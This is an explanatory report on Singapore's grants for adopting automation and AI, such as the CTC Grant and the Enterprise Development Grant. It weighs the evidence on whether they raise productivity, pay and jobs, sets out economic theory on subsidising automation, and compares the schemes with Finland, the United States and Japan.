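| CTC Grant | Up to 70 per cent of the project's cost | A pay rise, skills allowance or career development plan for every affected local worker | e2i pays only if the firm has met its commitments |
| Enterprise Development Grant | Up to 50 per cent | Higher pay, new jobs, redesigned jobs or training | Enterprise Singapore verifies the project and an auditor checks the costs before payment |
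| Productivity Solutions Grant | Part of the price of a listed product | No duty to report pay rises | Enterprise Singapore audits a sample of projects |
| Enterprise Innovation Scheme | A tax deduction larger than the sum spent | No worker outcome, as far as the public rules go | Through the tax system |

A firm can also use more than one scheme. In October 2026 NTUC and the consultancy KPMG agreed to launch a programme that combines the CTC Grant with the Enterprise Workforce Transformation Package, which pays up to $150,000 per company for workforce consultants, staff development and related technology. *NTUC, KPMG ink partnership to help companies adopt AI* (Fok, 2026) describes it as the first programme to let companies use both, at different stages of the same transformation.

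### One grant from start to finish: SBS Transit

SBS Transit, which runs buses and trains, was the first public transport operator to use the CTC Grant for a transformation project. It formed its Company Training Committee with the National Transport Workers' Union in 2019, three years before the grant opened for applications. Companies without a union can also form a committee, usually by signing a memorandum of understanding with NTUC.

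SBS Transit's technicians used to inspect tyres by hand, which took 30 to 40 minutes a bus. With the new system, someone drives the bus through a lane with cameras, strobe lights and ground sensors, and AI software measures tyre pressure and tread and looks for damage within minutes. A second project uses monitoring software from Stratio to detect early signs that a battery or another part is about to fail. The company retrains technicians to interpret this data and calls them Diagnostic Experts.

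Once the worker side has endorsed a plan, the firm applies to e2i. If e2i approves, it issues a Letter of Award that records what the firm has promised its workers. The firm then has one year to buy and install everything, and claims the grant afterwards.

SBS Transit created a career scheme for its workers with a skills roadmap and better pay. NTUC's *Close to 10,000 workers to benefit from CTC Grant* (2025) estimated that the scheme could benefit more than 50 people. Yeo's *Higher salaries, career progression for nearly 10,000 workers* (2025) reports that maintenance staff train for four to five months to qualify as Diagnostic Experts, and that the first group switched to the role in January 2025. The scheme is also open to diploma graduates and people changing careers, including some who do not yet work at SBS Transit. NTUC's reports on the project do not include figures for how much more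 a Diagnostic Expert earns.

They are more precise about what the company gains. *NTUC Company Training Committee Grant fuels SBS Transit's AI bus maintenance transformation* (Yeo, 2025) reports that the tyre system should save about 2,000 working hours and $67,000 a year at one depot. The forecast for three depots is three times as large, and SBS Transit expects to save 12,000 hours a year once all its depots have the system. Two thousand hours is roughly one full-time job, which fits NTUC's expectation that the system will free one technician per workshop for more valuable work. The hours saved across all depots would equal about six jobs. NTUC's reports mention no dismissals. But if SBS Transit hires six fewer technicians over the next few years, no count of the grant's effects will include the people who would have got those jobs.

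SBS Transit's chief executive, Jeffrey Sim, said the company passes on productivity savings to staff. The tyre system's savings alone would fund only small raises. If the company gave the whole $200,000 the system saved at three depots to 50 Diagnostic Experts, each would get about $330 more a month, leaving nothing to cover the company's own share of the cost. Battery and component monitoring may save more, but NTUC has given no figure for those savings.

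Sim also said the grant made it possible to adopt technologies "that would otherwise be cost-prohibitive". If so, the company would not have adopted them without the grant, which is plausible. Suppose the equipment for one depot cost $300,000 (an invented figure). Savings of $67,000 a year would repay that in four and a half years, but if the state paid 70 per cent, the company would recover its own share in 16 months. However, Sim's statement is weak evidence either way, because he was thanking the organisation that had given his company the money. A large transport company can also usually borrow for equipment that pays for itself.

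e2i, NTUC's own institute, decides whether a firm has delivered the promised benefits, but its public guidance does not specify what proof it requires before it pays. NTUC representatives also endorse the firm's plan, and NTUC announces the results. Union involvement helps with checking because officials in a depot can find out from members whether they have received a promised raise. But NTUC also has reasons to want many approvals and favourable results. The government gave it $100 million for the grant in 2022 and another $200 million in 2025, and the grant can bring in members. Dr.Bags, a leather restoration company with about 40 staff, became unionised after it formed its committee and now pays the union fees of its whole workforce, according to NTUC (2023).

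### Can a firm take the money and still cut jobs?

A firm that takes a grant can still lay off workers. In October 2026, when Steve Forbes of Forbes Media asked about the jobs that AI would displace, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the government expects firms to help workers reskill when they take certain grants, but that this "does not mean that the company cannot lay off workers". *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (Devaraj, 2026) reports that he instead asks companies to retrench only as a last resort, pay retrenchment benefits, give advance notice and tell the unions, which can then help people retrain and find other work. Neither e2i nor Enterprise Singapore lists these requests among the published terms of its grant.

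NTUC's Ng Chee Meng made a stronger promise, that NTUC would work with companies to adopt AI "not to replace workers and jobs, but to augment workers". The CTC rules partly support this, since a firm that must give every affected worker a benefit will find it awkward to dismiss some of them. But e2i does not say whether someone who loses their job because of the project counts as an affected worker, or how long the firm must keep people on after collecting the money. In practice, the worker side's right to refuse its endorsement probably protects jobs better than the written rules do.

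The CTC Grant's main safeguard is that it pays firms only after they deliver what they promised, which offers no protection once a firm has the money. If a firm delivers a promised pay rise, collects the grant and then freezes pay for the next three years, no published rule appears to let e2i recover the money, although individual Letters of Award may allow it.

Enterprise Singapore withholds or takes back Enterprise Development Grant money if a firm breaches the grant's conditions, and examines the firm's later applications more closely, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on AGO report on ESG* (2020). The case that prompted the question concerned the rule that Singaporeans must own at least 30 per cent of the company. No public case seems to involve a firm that broke a promise to its workers.

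Such a case might be hard to detect. To claim the Enterprise Development Grant, a firm submits a summary report, evidence of what the project delivered (for example, a consultant's report or photographs of equipment) and records of its costs. An Enterprise Singapore officer may ask for more or visit the site. The agency's public checklist does not specifically list evidence that wages rose or that staff completed training.

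Enterprise Singapore audited more than 1,100 Productivity Solutions Grant projects in three years and found about 3 per cent in breach, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on data on post-disbursement audits on PSG-funded projects* (2025). The audited grants were small, averaging about $7,900. The minister did not say what share of projects the audits covered or how much money the agency had recovered, though the MP had asked for both figures. If firms took up grants as fast as they did before September 2021, the audits covered fewer than one project in fifty. The audits check for misuse, so a firm could pass one without having raised anyone's pay.

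### Did the grants make firms more productive?

Firms that apply for grants tend to differ from firms that do not. An ambitious owner, for example, may be more likely both to apply and to expand, so a simple comparison would attribute to the grant some growth that came from the owner's ambition. Trade ministry economists Chua, Lee and Lee (2015) faced this problem in *Impact Evaluation of SPRING's Capability Development Grant Scheme*. The grant, a predecessor of the Enterprise Development Grant, paid up to 70 per cent of a project's cost. The economists first matched firms in the scheme with similar firms outside it. The two groups' revenues still followed different paths, and the firms in the scheme came through the downturn of 2008 and 2009 noticeably better, which led the economists to suspect that they were better firms to begin with.

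The economists therefore dropped the firms that never joined and compared firms that joined early with firms that joined later, since both had chosen to apply. They had yearly data from 2001 to 2013 on about 1,200 firms, which had completed 1,904 projects. On average, revenue was 9.3 per cent higher after a firm joined. When they subtracted the grant, which some firms might have recorded as revenue, the effect fell to 6.7 per cent.

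The economists' estimate was more than six times as large before they adjusted for general economic conditions, differences between firms and each firm's own growth trend. Their data also included what each firm paid its staff, but they reported only the effect on revenue.

Liu, Lee and Qian (2023) later studied the Productivity Solutions Grant in *Impact Evaluation of SMEs Go Digital Programme*. They looked at firms that used the grant for digital products, which accounted for about 88 per cent of approved applications, and at Start Digital, a smaller grant for firms new to software. They left out equipment, so their results are of little use for judging grants for dishwashers or cleaning robots. Using data from 2017 to 2020, they compared recipients with other firms, and recipients of large grants with recipients of small ones. They controlled for lasting differences between firms, events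 that affected a whole sector and other government support.

The average Productivity Solutions Grant raised value-added per worker by 3.0 per cent. Value-added is roughly a firm's sales minus what it pays other businesses for goods and services, which leaves the income available for wages and profits. Among firms grouped by revenue, those with less than $1 million gained most, at 6.4 per cent. Software for a particular trade raised value-added per worker by 4.0 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent for general office software. The gain was 10.3 per cent in security, where the products included surveillance systems that reduce the need for guards.

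These gains may not be typical. Three quarters of the recipient firms first received the grant in 2020, when the state paid up to 80 per cent of the price and firms badly needed software for remote work and visitor control. Liu and colleagues could not tell whether the unusually large gains of that year would last. They also excluded firms that appeared to have closed, so any firms that bought unhelpful software and then failed would be missing from the estimate.

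In the newest study, *Impact Evaluation of Enterprise Singapore's Enterprise Development Grant (EDG)*, Ngoh and Lee (2026) followed firms from 2019 to 2022 and compared recipients with similar firms that had not taken the grant. They allowed for other grants and for lasting differences between firms, such as the quality of management. A typical grant raised revenue by 1.9 per cent a year and value-added by 1.6 per cent a year, with larger percentage effects among small and medium-sized firms. The effects were smaller for EDG-I, a version of the grant for groups of firms led by one large company.

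The table sets the three studies side by side. A dash means that the economists reported no result.

| Grant | Years of data | Compared with | Revenue | Value-added | Employees | Average local pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability Development Grant | 2001–2013 | Firms that joined later | +9.3% | – | – | – |
| Productivity Solutions Grant (digital products) | 2017–2020 | Non-recipients and firms with smaller grants | +2.2% | +4.1% | +1.0% | +0.4% |
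| Start Digital | 2017–2020 | The same | +1.6% | +2.4% | +0.5% | +0.3% |
| Enterprise Development Grant | 2019–2022 | Similar non-recipients | +1.9% a year | +1.6% a year | – | – |
| EDG-I | 2020–2022 | Similar non-recipients | +0.7% a year | +1.2% a year | – | – |

The effects are positive throughout, but the evidence for the Enterprise Development Grant is weaker than for the digital grants. Ngoh and Lee accepted results significant at the 10 per cent level, while Liu and colleagues used the stricter 5 per cent level. Ngoh and Lee also report no check for grant money that firms had booked as revenue; such a check cut the estimate by more than a quarter in 2015. Their method cannot allow for differences between firms that change over time. If a firm hired an energetic new manager who then applied for a grant and won new customers, the grant would look more effective than it was.

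### Did pay and jobs improve?

Only Liu and colleagues reported pay and jobs, and they studied a grant that does not require firms to raise pay. Employment grew by 1.0 per cent at firms that received an average-sized Productivity Solutions Grant, so the software did not lead these firms to shrink their workforce, at least in the short run. Average local pay rose by 0.4 per cent, or $12 for someone on $3,000 a month. The ministry's online summary of the study gives the productivity and revenue results but leaves out those for pay and jobs.

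Existing staff may have received even less than the $12. If a firm hires a well-paid specialist to run its new software, average pay goes up even if no existing employee gets a rise. Liu and colleagues list hiring more skilled workers as one way digital products might raise average pay.

Their results also allow a rough estimate of who received the extra income. Local employment rose by 0.9 per cent and local workers' average pay by 0.4 per cent, so firms' total spending on local pay rose by about 1.3 per cent. Value-added rose by 4.1 per cent. In a firm where local workers used to receive half of value-added, they would now receive about 48.7 per cent. This is a much milder version of what happened in the cleaning company with the robot. These figures partly support the ministry's 2021 argument that productivity would lay the foundations for higher pay.

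A comparable estimate for the Enterprise Development Grant would be more useful, because it would help show whether a worker condition changes the outcome. Ngoh and Lee reported no results for pay or jobs, although their data cover years before and after the condition took effect in April 2020. Even with those results, comparing the two periods would be difficult because the pandemic began at almost the same time.

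Kenneth Goh, a nominated MP, noticed this and asked whether Enterprise Singapore had looked beyond revenue and value-added. In the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on broader impact of projects* (2026), Tan See Leng answered that the agency also tracks estimated cost savings, which recipients put at an average of $200,000 a year in 2025. A firm can cut costs by wasting less material or by employing fewer people, so a large saving could be good or bad for workers. Tan mentioned neither pay nor jobs, although every recipient now has to make a commitment to its workers.

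Other replies to parliament follow the same pattern. When opposition MP Leon Perera asked how the government measures the effect of its grants, the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQ on outcome indicators for grants* (2022) cited two forecasts from Enterprise Singapore's annual review: the value-added that firms commit to achieve and the number of skilled jobs they expect to create. It also cited a survey of 129 companies that had used the Productivity Solutions Grant, in which more than 80 per cent of projects saved time or money or brought in revenue. The reply doesn't mention pay or a comparison group for the survey.

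In February 2026 another opposition MP, Kenneth Tiong, asked whether the ministry tracks what happens to recipients of the two grants after the first year. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on tracking post-disbursement outcomes of productivity solutions grant* (2026), the government reviews products and vendors under the Productivity Solutions Grant using feedback from firms and trade associations. For the Enterprise Development Grant, the agency monitors whether firms meet the project milestones they committed to. The reply describes no tracking after the first year and mentions no worker outcomes.

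The ministry's economists have data that could show what happened to low-paid or older workers at firms that received grants. For *Measuring Firm-Level Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Effects on Firm Performance* (2026), one of them linked records of individual firms' government grants to local employment by wage and age group, though the study examined firms' use of AI, not the effect of a grant. In *Impact of the Jobs Growth Incentive (JGI) Scheme*, government economists did a similar analysis of a hiring subsidy, estimating how many more local workers firms hired and how much the subsidy raised the wages of local hires.

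### How much of NTUC's 5 per cent is additional?

No official evaluation of the CTC Grant appears to exist, so the case for it depends on NTUC's own figures. By September 2025 NTUC had approved more than 700 projects at over 500 companies, and more than 70 of the projects used AI. It said nearly 10,000 workers would benefit through career development plans, skills allowances or pay rises averaging 5 per cent above the annual increment. Later announcements do not seem to have updated these totals.

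The scheme has grown quickly. In November 2023 it covered 1,494 workers at 84 companies. NTUC (2024) counted 3,062 workers at 150 companies by March 2024, and nearly 6,000 at about 260 that November. The scheme is still much smaller than the wage credit, which reached more than 710,000 workers. It also reaches only a minority of the firms that have taken the first step of forming a Company Training Committee. NTUC had helped to form more than 3,600 of these committees by September 2025.

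Not all of the 10,000 will get a pay rise. In November 2024 NTUC reported that 4,475 workers were due one and that another 1,410, about a quarter of the total, would receive only a career development plan. The 2025 announcement combines pay rises, plans and allowances in one total, but if the proportions have stayed the same, about 7,500 workers were due a rise. For someone earning $3,000 a month, a 5 per cent rise would be $150 a month, compared with the $12 that the unconditional grant seems to have produced.

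But the $12 is an estimate of what firms paid beyond what they would have paid without the grant, while the $150 is what they promised to pay. In 2023 NTUC carefully described the average rise as one that companies had committed to and that was "intended to be above their annual increment". By September 2025 the wording was less careful. NTUC's press release said the grant "will impact" close to 10,000 workers, while Yeo's article of the same day said that workers "have received" the 5 per cent. Firms have a year to complete a project, and many of the 700 had won approval only that year (the government counted just over 400 in its budget speech in February), so some of those workers must still have been waiting for the rise.

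Even if every firm keeps its promise, the 5 per cent does not measure what the grant achieved, because the employer also sets the annual increment. A firm that normally raises pay by 4 per cent a year could promise 5 per cent on top of the increment and then set the increment at 2 per cent. It could truthfully report a rise of 5 per cent above the increment, but its staff would get 7 per cent in total, only 3 points more than usual. This can happen without dishonesty, since a manager with a fixed pay budget may feel that workers who are getting a special rise can do with a smaller ordinary one.

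Some firms would have given the extra rise anyway, for example to keep technicians whose new skills attract other employers. Firms that apply are probably also unusual. They have a plan to invest, a manager willing to sit on a committee with a union and enough money to fund the project until the refund arrives, and many would have raised pay faster than average without the grant. The 2015 evaluation gives an idea of how misleading this can be. Its first estimate of the effect on revenue shrank to less than a sixth of its size once the economists made a fair comparison. Nobody knows whether the 5 per cent would shrink as much.

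According to NTUC's figures, companies joined in waves, so an economist could fairly compare pay at firms that joined in 2023 with pay at those that joined in 2025, as Chua and colleagues did for revenue, and include workers who left or lost their jobs. More simply, e2i could publish how many workers have received the promised benefits, which it has to establish for each firm before it pays.

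## Does economic theory support subsidising automation on condition that workers gain?

Even if every firm with a CTC Grant paid the promised 5 per cent rise, and none would have done so otherwise, the grant could still be a poor use of public money. Singapore already tops up low pay through the Workfare Income Supplement, without subsidising automation. To justify a scheme that does both, the government needs a reason to subsidise the machine and a reason to make the employer deliver the pay rise. Economists have written a great deal about whether governments should subsidise or tax automation, but the best-known papers do not cover subsidies that require firms to make promises to workers, so their arguments only partly apply to the grant.

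### Why would a government pay for a firm's machines?

A firm that expects a machine to pay for itself can buy it without help. The usual case for a subsidy is that something prevents purchases that would benefit the country. For example, when the first restaurant tries a dishwashing robot, its competitors learn the result without buying one, so each restaurant has a reason to let another go first. Economists call such benefits to others spillovers. A bank may also refuse to lend to a small company that has a sound plan but no collateral.

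Both arguments are weaker for Singapore's grants than they first seem. Some of the better evidence on spillovers concerns research, not buying equipment. *Estimating the benefits of targeted R&D subsidies* (2013), a study of Finnish research grants, estimated the return to society at 30 to 50 per cent, but the spillovers were smaller than the effects on the firms' own profits. A restaurant that picks an ordering system from a government list invents nothing, so its rivals have less to learn from it.

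The credit argument fits the CTC Grant badly because e2i pays only after the firm has bought everything and met its commitments. A firm that cannot borrow the $200,000 it needs for a project cannot start it, even if it expects a refund later. A loan guarantee would probably help the firm more and cost the state less.

### How automation affects pay and jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed a widely used model that treats production as a list of tasks, each done by people or by machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the labour share. It also lowers costs, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that remain. Sometimes it creates new tasks for people, such as maintaining the machines. In rough percentages:

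change in total pay = productivity gain − displacement + new tasks

Suppose people do 60 of every 100 tasks in an industry and receive 60 per cent of its income. Machines then take over six of those tasks, which cuts the labour share to 54 per cent. If output rises by 4 per cent, total pay falls by about 6 per cent. New tasks that bring the labour share back to 57 per cent would reduce the loss to about 1 per cent. Without new tasks, output would have to rise by 11 per cent to keep total pay unchanged.

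Job creation has so far more than offset displacement for most types of technology, according to a review of studies covering four decades of technological change (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, *Technology and jobs*, 2022). Low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers still suffered, and they include many of the people Singapore's schemes are meant to help.

A subsidy can make the balance worse by changing which machines firms buy. Suppose a cleaner costs $2,000 a month and a robot that does the same work costs $2,100. No firm would buy the robot. If the state pays 10 per cent of its cost, the firm pays $1,890 and replaces the cleaner, although the country now spends more to get the same floors cleaned. The loss is only $100 a month if the cleaner soon finds an equally good job, but much larger otherwise. With a 70 per cent subsidy, the firm would gain by replacing the cleaner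 with any robot that costs less than about $6,670 a month.

Officials would presumably reject such an extreme case, but it shows a problem with additionality. A scheme that avoids deadweight pays for machines that firms would not have bought at full price. Unless spillovers or a shortage of credit explain why, these machines add the least to productivity.

### Do taxes already favour machines?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that American taxes already push firms towards automation. According to the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, they estimate that labour has faced an effective tax rate of about 25 per cent over the past 40 years, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15 per cent in the 1990s to about 5 per cent. Brookings' summary, *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation*,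 puts the labour rate higher, at more than 28.5 per cent. In July 2025 Congress made the immediate write-off of equipment permanent, so the gap has probably not narrowed since.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that, in their model, ideal taxes on capital and labour would raise employment by 4.02 per cent and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. A special tax on automation would then be unnecessary. They recommend one only if governments cannot reform the wider tax system.

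The paper's result depends on how strongly workers and investors respond to taxes. Economists have usually wanted to tax capital lightly because they expect investors to cut back sharply if taxes rise. The paper instead relies on historical evidence that capital and labour respond about equally, as BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* explains. The Tax Foundation objects that the argument ignores what workers do once a machine frees them from a task. When a self-checkout machine replaces a shop assistant at the till, for example, the assistant can help customers elsewhere in the store. This is a fair point about some machines, but it assumes the shop keeps the assistant.

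Nobody seems to have made the same calculation for Singapore. Employers there must pay into workers' savings accounts, which raises the cost of labour, but this is only partly like a tax because the money belongs to the worker. The Enterprise Innovation Scheme already lowers the after-tax cost of adopting AI. Adding a grant of up to 70 per cent gives employers a strong incentive to choose machines over workers, unless the worker outcomes offset it.

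### Four arguments for slowing or steering automation

Even with neutral taxes, firms might automate too fast. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2025) model displaced workers who move to new work slowly and cannot borrow enough to live on in the meantime. A firm weighs the cost of a machine against years of future savings, but does not count the hardship of a former employee who has little income now and cannot borrow against future wages. A tax that slows automation can therefore make the economy more efficient, even if the government does not aim to reduce inequality. An earlier version (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) estimated that the best policy would raise welfare by 4 per cent, and found important gains even with generous social insurance. The argument assumes that the government cannot directly fix workers' shortage of cash.

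Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* justifies a robot tax as a way to reduce inequality. Income tax is too blunt to fully help people whose wages robots push down, and a tax on robots helps a little. The best rate in the United States is low, between 1 and 3.7 per cent of a robot's value, according to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*. That would be $2,000 to $7,400 on a $200,000 robot, whereas a CTC Grant could pay the buyer $140,000. The best rate may fall as automation spreads, even if inequality grows. Costinot and Werning also conclude that technological progress is always welcome.

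Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, would tax robots only until today's routine workers retire. They assume that these workers can no longer switch to non-routine jobs, while young people can choose their skills with robots in mind. This assumption is fairly realistic for Singapore's many older low-paid workers, but much less so for a 25-year-old accountant.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, ask which innovations a government should encourage. An innovation is better for workers if it makes labour more useful, if the people it affects are poor, and if the goods involved take a lot of labour to produce. Steering innovation is worth more where safety nets work badly. But once labour loses enough of its value, the benefits of steering decline and the best policy shifts towards redistributing income.

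None of this rules out a conditional grant, but it makes a subsidy for just replacing workers hard to defend. It also suggests that the gains usually promised to workers go to the wrong people, because all four papers concern workers whose jobs or skills lose value, while a promised pay rise goes to those the firm keeps. A training condition has a better basis in theory. If a firm retrains people for other work before it automates their tasks, it reduces the problem Beraja and Zorzi identify, which is the time workers spend without income. Korinek and Stiglitz's argument supports selective funding, for example of a machine that a cleaner operates but not one that does the cleaner's whole job.

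### When does a firm accept the condition?

A firm will take a conditional grant if

grant > cost of the promise + cost of the paperwork

A pay rise counts as a cost of the promise only if the firm would not have given it anyway. Suppose a firm gets 70 per cent support for a $200,000 project, or $140,000, and promises a 5 per cent rise to 15 workers who each earn $3,000 a month. The rise costs $150 a month per worker, or $27,000 a year in total, before the employer's savings contributions. Suppose also that the application, the committee's time and the final claim cost another $10,000.

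Ignoring interest, the grant then covers the cost of the promise for almost five years. If the firm has to keep up the rise for only one year, it keeps $103,000 of the grant. It may need much of that money to make the project worthwhile. But if it would have automated anyway, the $103,000 is a windfall, and the state has spent $140,000 to get workers $27,000. The state could instead have given each of the 15 workers more than $9,300 with the same money.

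If the firm had already planned the pay rise, the promise costs it nothing and the firm gains $130,000. The table shows what the public money buys in each case.

| | Rise would not have happened | Rise would have happened anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm would not have automated** | A new project and $27,000 a year in extra pay | A new project |
| **Firm would have automated anyway** | $27,000 a year in extra pay | Nothing |

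Demanding more of firms in return for the grant can backfire. Suppose e2i required firms to maintain the pay rise for six years, at a cost of $162,000. A firm that had planned to automate without raising pay would now refuse the grant and buy the machine with its own money. A firm that would automate only with the grant would refuse too. It would not pay the full price of $200,000, so it must expect to gain less than that from the machine. Taking the grant would mean spending $232,000, made up of $60,000 for its share of the project, $10,000 for paperwork and $162,000 for wages. Only firms that had already planned the pay rise would still apply. The stricter rule would appear to secure more for workers, but every promised pay rise would be deadweight, because the firm would have given it without the grant.

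The calculation is a little too gloomy, because better pay can reduce staff turnover and so partly pay for itself.

### How a pay condition can cost jobs

The promise also affects how many people the firm keeps. Each of the 15 workers costs $36,000 a year before the rise and $37,800 after it. Suppose software could do one worker's job for $37,000 a year. Without the condition, the firm keeps the worker because the software costs $1,000 more. With the condition, the software costs $800 less than the worker, so a rule meant to share the gains from automation gives the firm a reason to automate one more job. The condition works like the taxes on labour that Acemoglu and colleagues criticise.

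The firm saves more if it cuts more jobs. If it keeps only ten workers, the promised rise costs $18,000 a year instead of $27,000. A 5 per cent rise will make replacing workers worthwhile only in jobs that machines can already do at about the same cost as people, and the union can refuse to endorse a plan that cuts staff. But the incentive to cut jobs grows with the size of the rise, so the most ambitious pay conditions carry the greatest risk of job losses.

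The government could instead require the firm to raise average pay by 5 per cent, to keep at least 15 employees, or to raise its total monthly payroll by 5 per cent, from $45,000 to $47,250. The table shows which of these conditions the firm would meet under five plans.

| What the firm does | Average monthly pay | Employees | Monthly payroll | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all 15 and raises their pay by 5% | $3,150 | 15 | $47,250 | All three |
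| Keeps 10 and raises their pay by 10% | $3,300 | 10 | $33,000 | Average pay |
| Keeps 10 on their old pay and hires 2 specialists on $9,000 | $4,000 | 12 | $48,000 | Average pay, payroll |
| Replaces 5 with part-timers on $2,000 | $2,667 | 15 | $40,000 | Headcount |
| Hires 5 more people on $3,000 | $3,000 | 20 | $60,000 | Headcount, payroll |

A firm can meet a condition on average pay and still dismiss a third of its staff. A headcount condition prevents this, but the firm can replace full-time jobs with part-time ones, and it may have to keep jobs nobody needs.

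A payroll condition removes much of the incentive to dismiss people. If the firm must spend $47,250 a month on wages, whoever receives them, it saves nothing by cutting a job. But it can still replace a dismissed worker with a newly hired specialist. Inflation also makes the target easier to meet, since ordinary pay rises of 2.5 per cent a year would reach it in two years. A firm that loses a large customer, however, could breach the condition through no fault of its own.

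The CTC Grant requires that every affected local worker benefit, so a firm can't meet its promise by hiring specialists. Combining this rule with a headcount condition would rule out every plan in the table except the first. But it would also cost firms more, which would deter some of the firms whose promises would make a difference.

Another way to avoid the incentive is to base the payment on the staff list from the day the firm applies. If the firm owes each of those 15 people a fixed sum, it owes the same total whether it later keeps 15 or ten. The five who leave are also paid, which wouldn't happen under a condition that covers only the pay of remaining staff.

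### What happened when governments attached no such conditions?

If firms would share the gains from subsidised machines with workers anyway, conditions only add cost. Two large studies suggest that, without conditions, firms create jobs but do not raise pay.

*Winners and Losers of Technology Grants* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2025) studies EU-backed machinery grants to small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers between 1994 and 2018. A typical grant was €80,000 and covered 15 to 35 per cent of the cost of equipment such as robots, laser cutters and computer-controlled machine tools. The agencies running the programme hoped it would support employment, but firms made their own hiring decisions and nobody enforced a target.

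The researchers compared firms that won a grant with firms that applied and lost. About 15 per cent of applications failed, often because the budget had run out or because the firm wanted second-hand machines or had already started the project. To make the comparison fairer, they used a machine-learning model to read the officials' written evaluations and estimate each firm's chance of winning, and compared winners and losers with similar chances. The two groups had been growing at similar rates before they applied.

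Over the next five years, winning a grant raised employment by 23 per cent and revenue by about 30 per cent. It had no detectable effect on wages, productivity, the labour share or the mix of skills. The grants cost the public about €40,000 per job. Most applications (74 per cent) mentioned expansion, while only 14 per cent mentioned reasons to do with labour. One manufacturer, for example, bought a robot and a machine tool because its old equipment could not make the larger, lighter pistons its customers needed.

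Profits rose by roughly the value of the grant, so owners gained. The people they hired also gained, but existing staff gained very little. Existing staff's income rose by about €500 around the time of the application, perhaps because they worked extra hours to install the machines. Hirvonen and colleagues suggest that wages may not have moved because unions and employers' associations in Finland set pay for whole industries.

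The study also casts doubt on the usual reasons for a subsidy. Only 6.3 per cent of the firms surveyed named a lack of credit as a highly important obstacle to innovation, and firms likely to be short of credit did not benefit more than others. Each euro of grant was associated with about one extra euro of spending on machinery. If a grant covers a quarter of the price, each euro of grant supports four euros of purchases, so by this measure firms would have spent about three of those four euros anyway.

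The American evidence concerns a tax break called bonus depreciation, which lets a firm deduct more of a machine's price from its taxable income in the year of purchase and less in later years. *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis, Garrett and colleagues, 2021) follows manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011 and compares the third that gained most from the tax break with the rest. Plants gain more in industries where tax rules normally spread deductions over a longer period. Equipment for making pulp and paper, for instance, has a seven-year schedule, so it gains more than equipment for cutting timber, which has a five-year one.

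The tax break reduced the cost of investment by only about 2.5 per cent on average, not counting its help to firms short of cash. By 2011, the plants that gained most from it had 7.8 per cent more capital and 9.5 per cent more employees than they would otherwise have had. Production jobs grew by 11.5 per cent, faster than other jobs. Average earnings fell by 2.7 per cent because the new hires were more often young or less educated. Productivity did not rise. Curtis and colleagues attribute 90 per cent of the growth in production jobs to plants making more goods because their costs had fallen.

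The two studies use different methods and reach much the same result. Liu and colleagues found a tiny effect on pay in Singapore, which is consistent with that result. None of these cases offers much support for the common claim that subsidised machines make workers more productive and that employers then pay them more.

The results on jobs are less certain. A firm that expands may take customers from a rival, which then cuts its own staff, and neither study can fully measure this. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, looked at whole American counties and still found that the tax break created jobs, at a cost of US$53,000 each. But employment rose and then levelled off while the stock of machines kept growing, which suggests that firms found it easier to replace workers over time. Bijnens, Humlum and Vanormelingen (2026) are using Belgian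 records to test whether firms buy the skills that new machines require from outside suppliers. If they do, a firm's staff records would miss some of the effects, and a condition that covers only its own employees would overlook some of the workers who gain or lose.

The type of investment matters even more. The Finnish firms mostly made specialised goods in small batches, which leaves little room for automating labour, and only 5 per cent of them mentioned software or other digital technology. Among the few firms whose only stated aim was to save labour, Hirvonen and colleagues found that employment rose less and the new jobs seemed to require more education, though the group was too small to be sure. Software that takes over office tasks is more like those labour-saving projects than the piston maker's robot.

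A headcount condition is probably unnecessary for a manufacturer that wants to expand, because it would have hired people anyway. The condition makes more sense for a project meant mainly to save labour. A pay condition addresses a real problem, since profits rose in Finland and wages did not, but it could reduce hiring at a firm that is expanding. Curtis and colleagues found that the tax break led to more investment where labour was cheaper, for example in states with weaker unions. If higher labour costs make such firms invest less, a permanent pay rise for every worker could prevent some of the new jobs, even where machines and workers complement each other.

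## How have other countries tied investment support to pay?

When Finland and the United States subsidised machines without a pay condition, firms hired more people but did not raise pay. Japan helps small firms buy equipment if they raise wages, which makes it the closest parallel to Singapore. The United States and Malaysia also tie public money to pay, but for other purposes. American tax credits reward clean-energy projects that pay construction workers the going local wage, and Malaysia pays employers for wage rises and training without funding any machines.

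### Japan's grants for raising the lowest wage

Japan's prefectures usually raise their minimum wages every autumn. The labour ministry's Business Improvement Subsidy helps small firms cope by helping to pay for time-saving equipment, such as a till that tracks stock. The firm must raise the lowest hourly wage at the workplace by at least 50 yen. The ministry then pays three quarters of the equipment's cost, or four fifths if the lowest wage was under 1,050 yen. The cap depends on the size of the rise and how many workers get it, and can reach 6 million yen.

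The *Guide to the Business Improvement Subsidy for Fiscal 2026*, from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, gives the example of a firm whose lowest hourly wage is ¥1,040. The firm raises eight workers to ¥1,130 and spends ¥6 million on equipment. The subsidy would cover four fifths of that spending, or ¥4.8 million, but it is capped at ¥4.5 million for a raise of this size. If each of the eight works 2,000 hours a year, the raise costs the firm ¥1.44 million a year, and the subsidy covers about three years of it.

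A regional labour bureau must approve the plan before the firm buys anything. The bureau pays only after the firm has raised wages, installed the equipment and reported the results. The firm must also write the new wage into its work rules. Dismissing staff or cutting wages can disqualify the firm. Singapore's grants seem to have no published rule of this kind.

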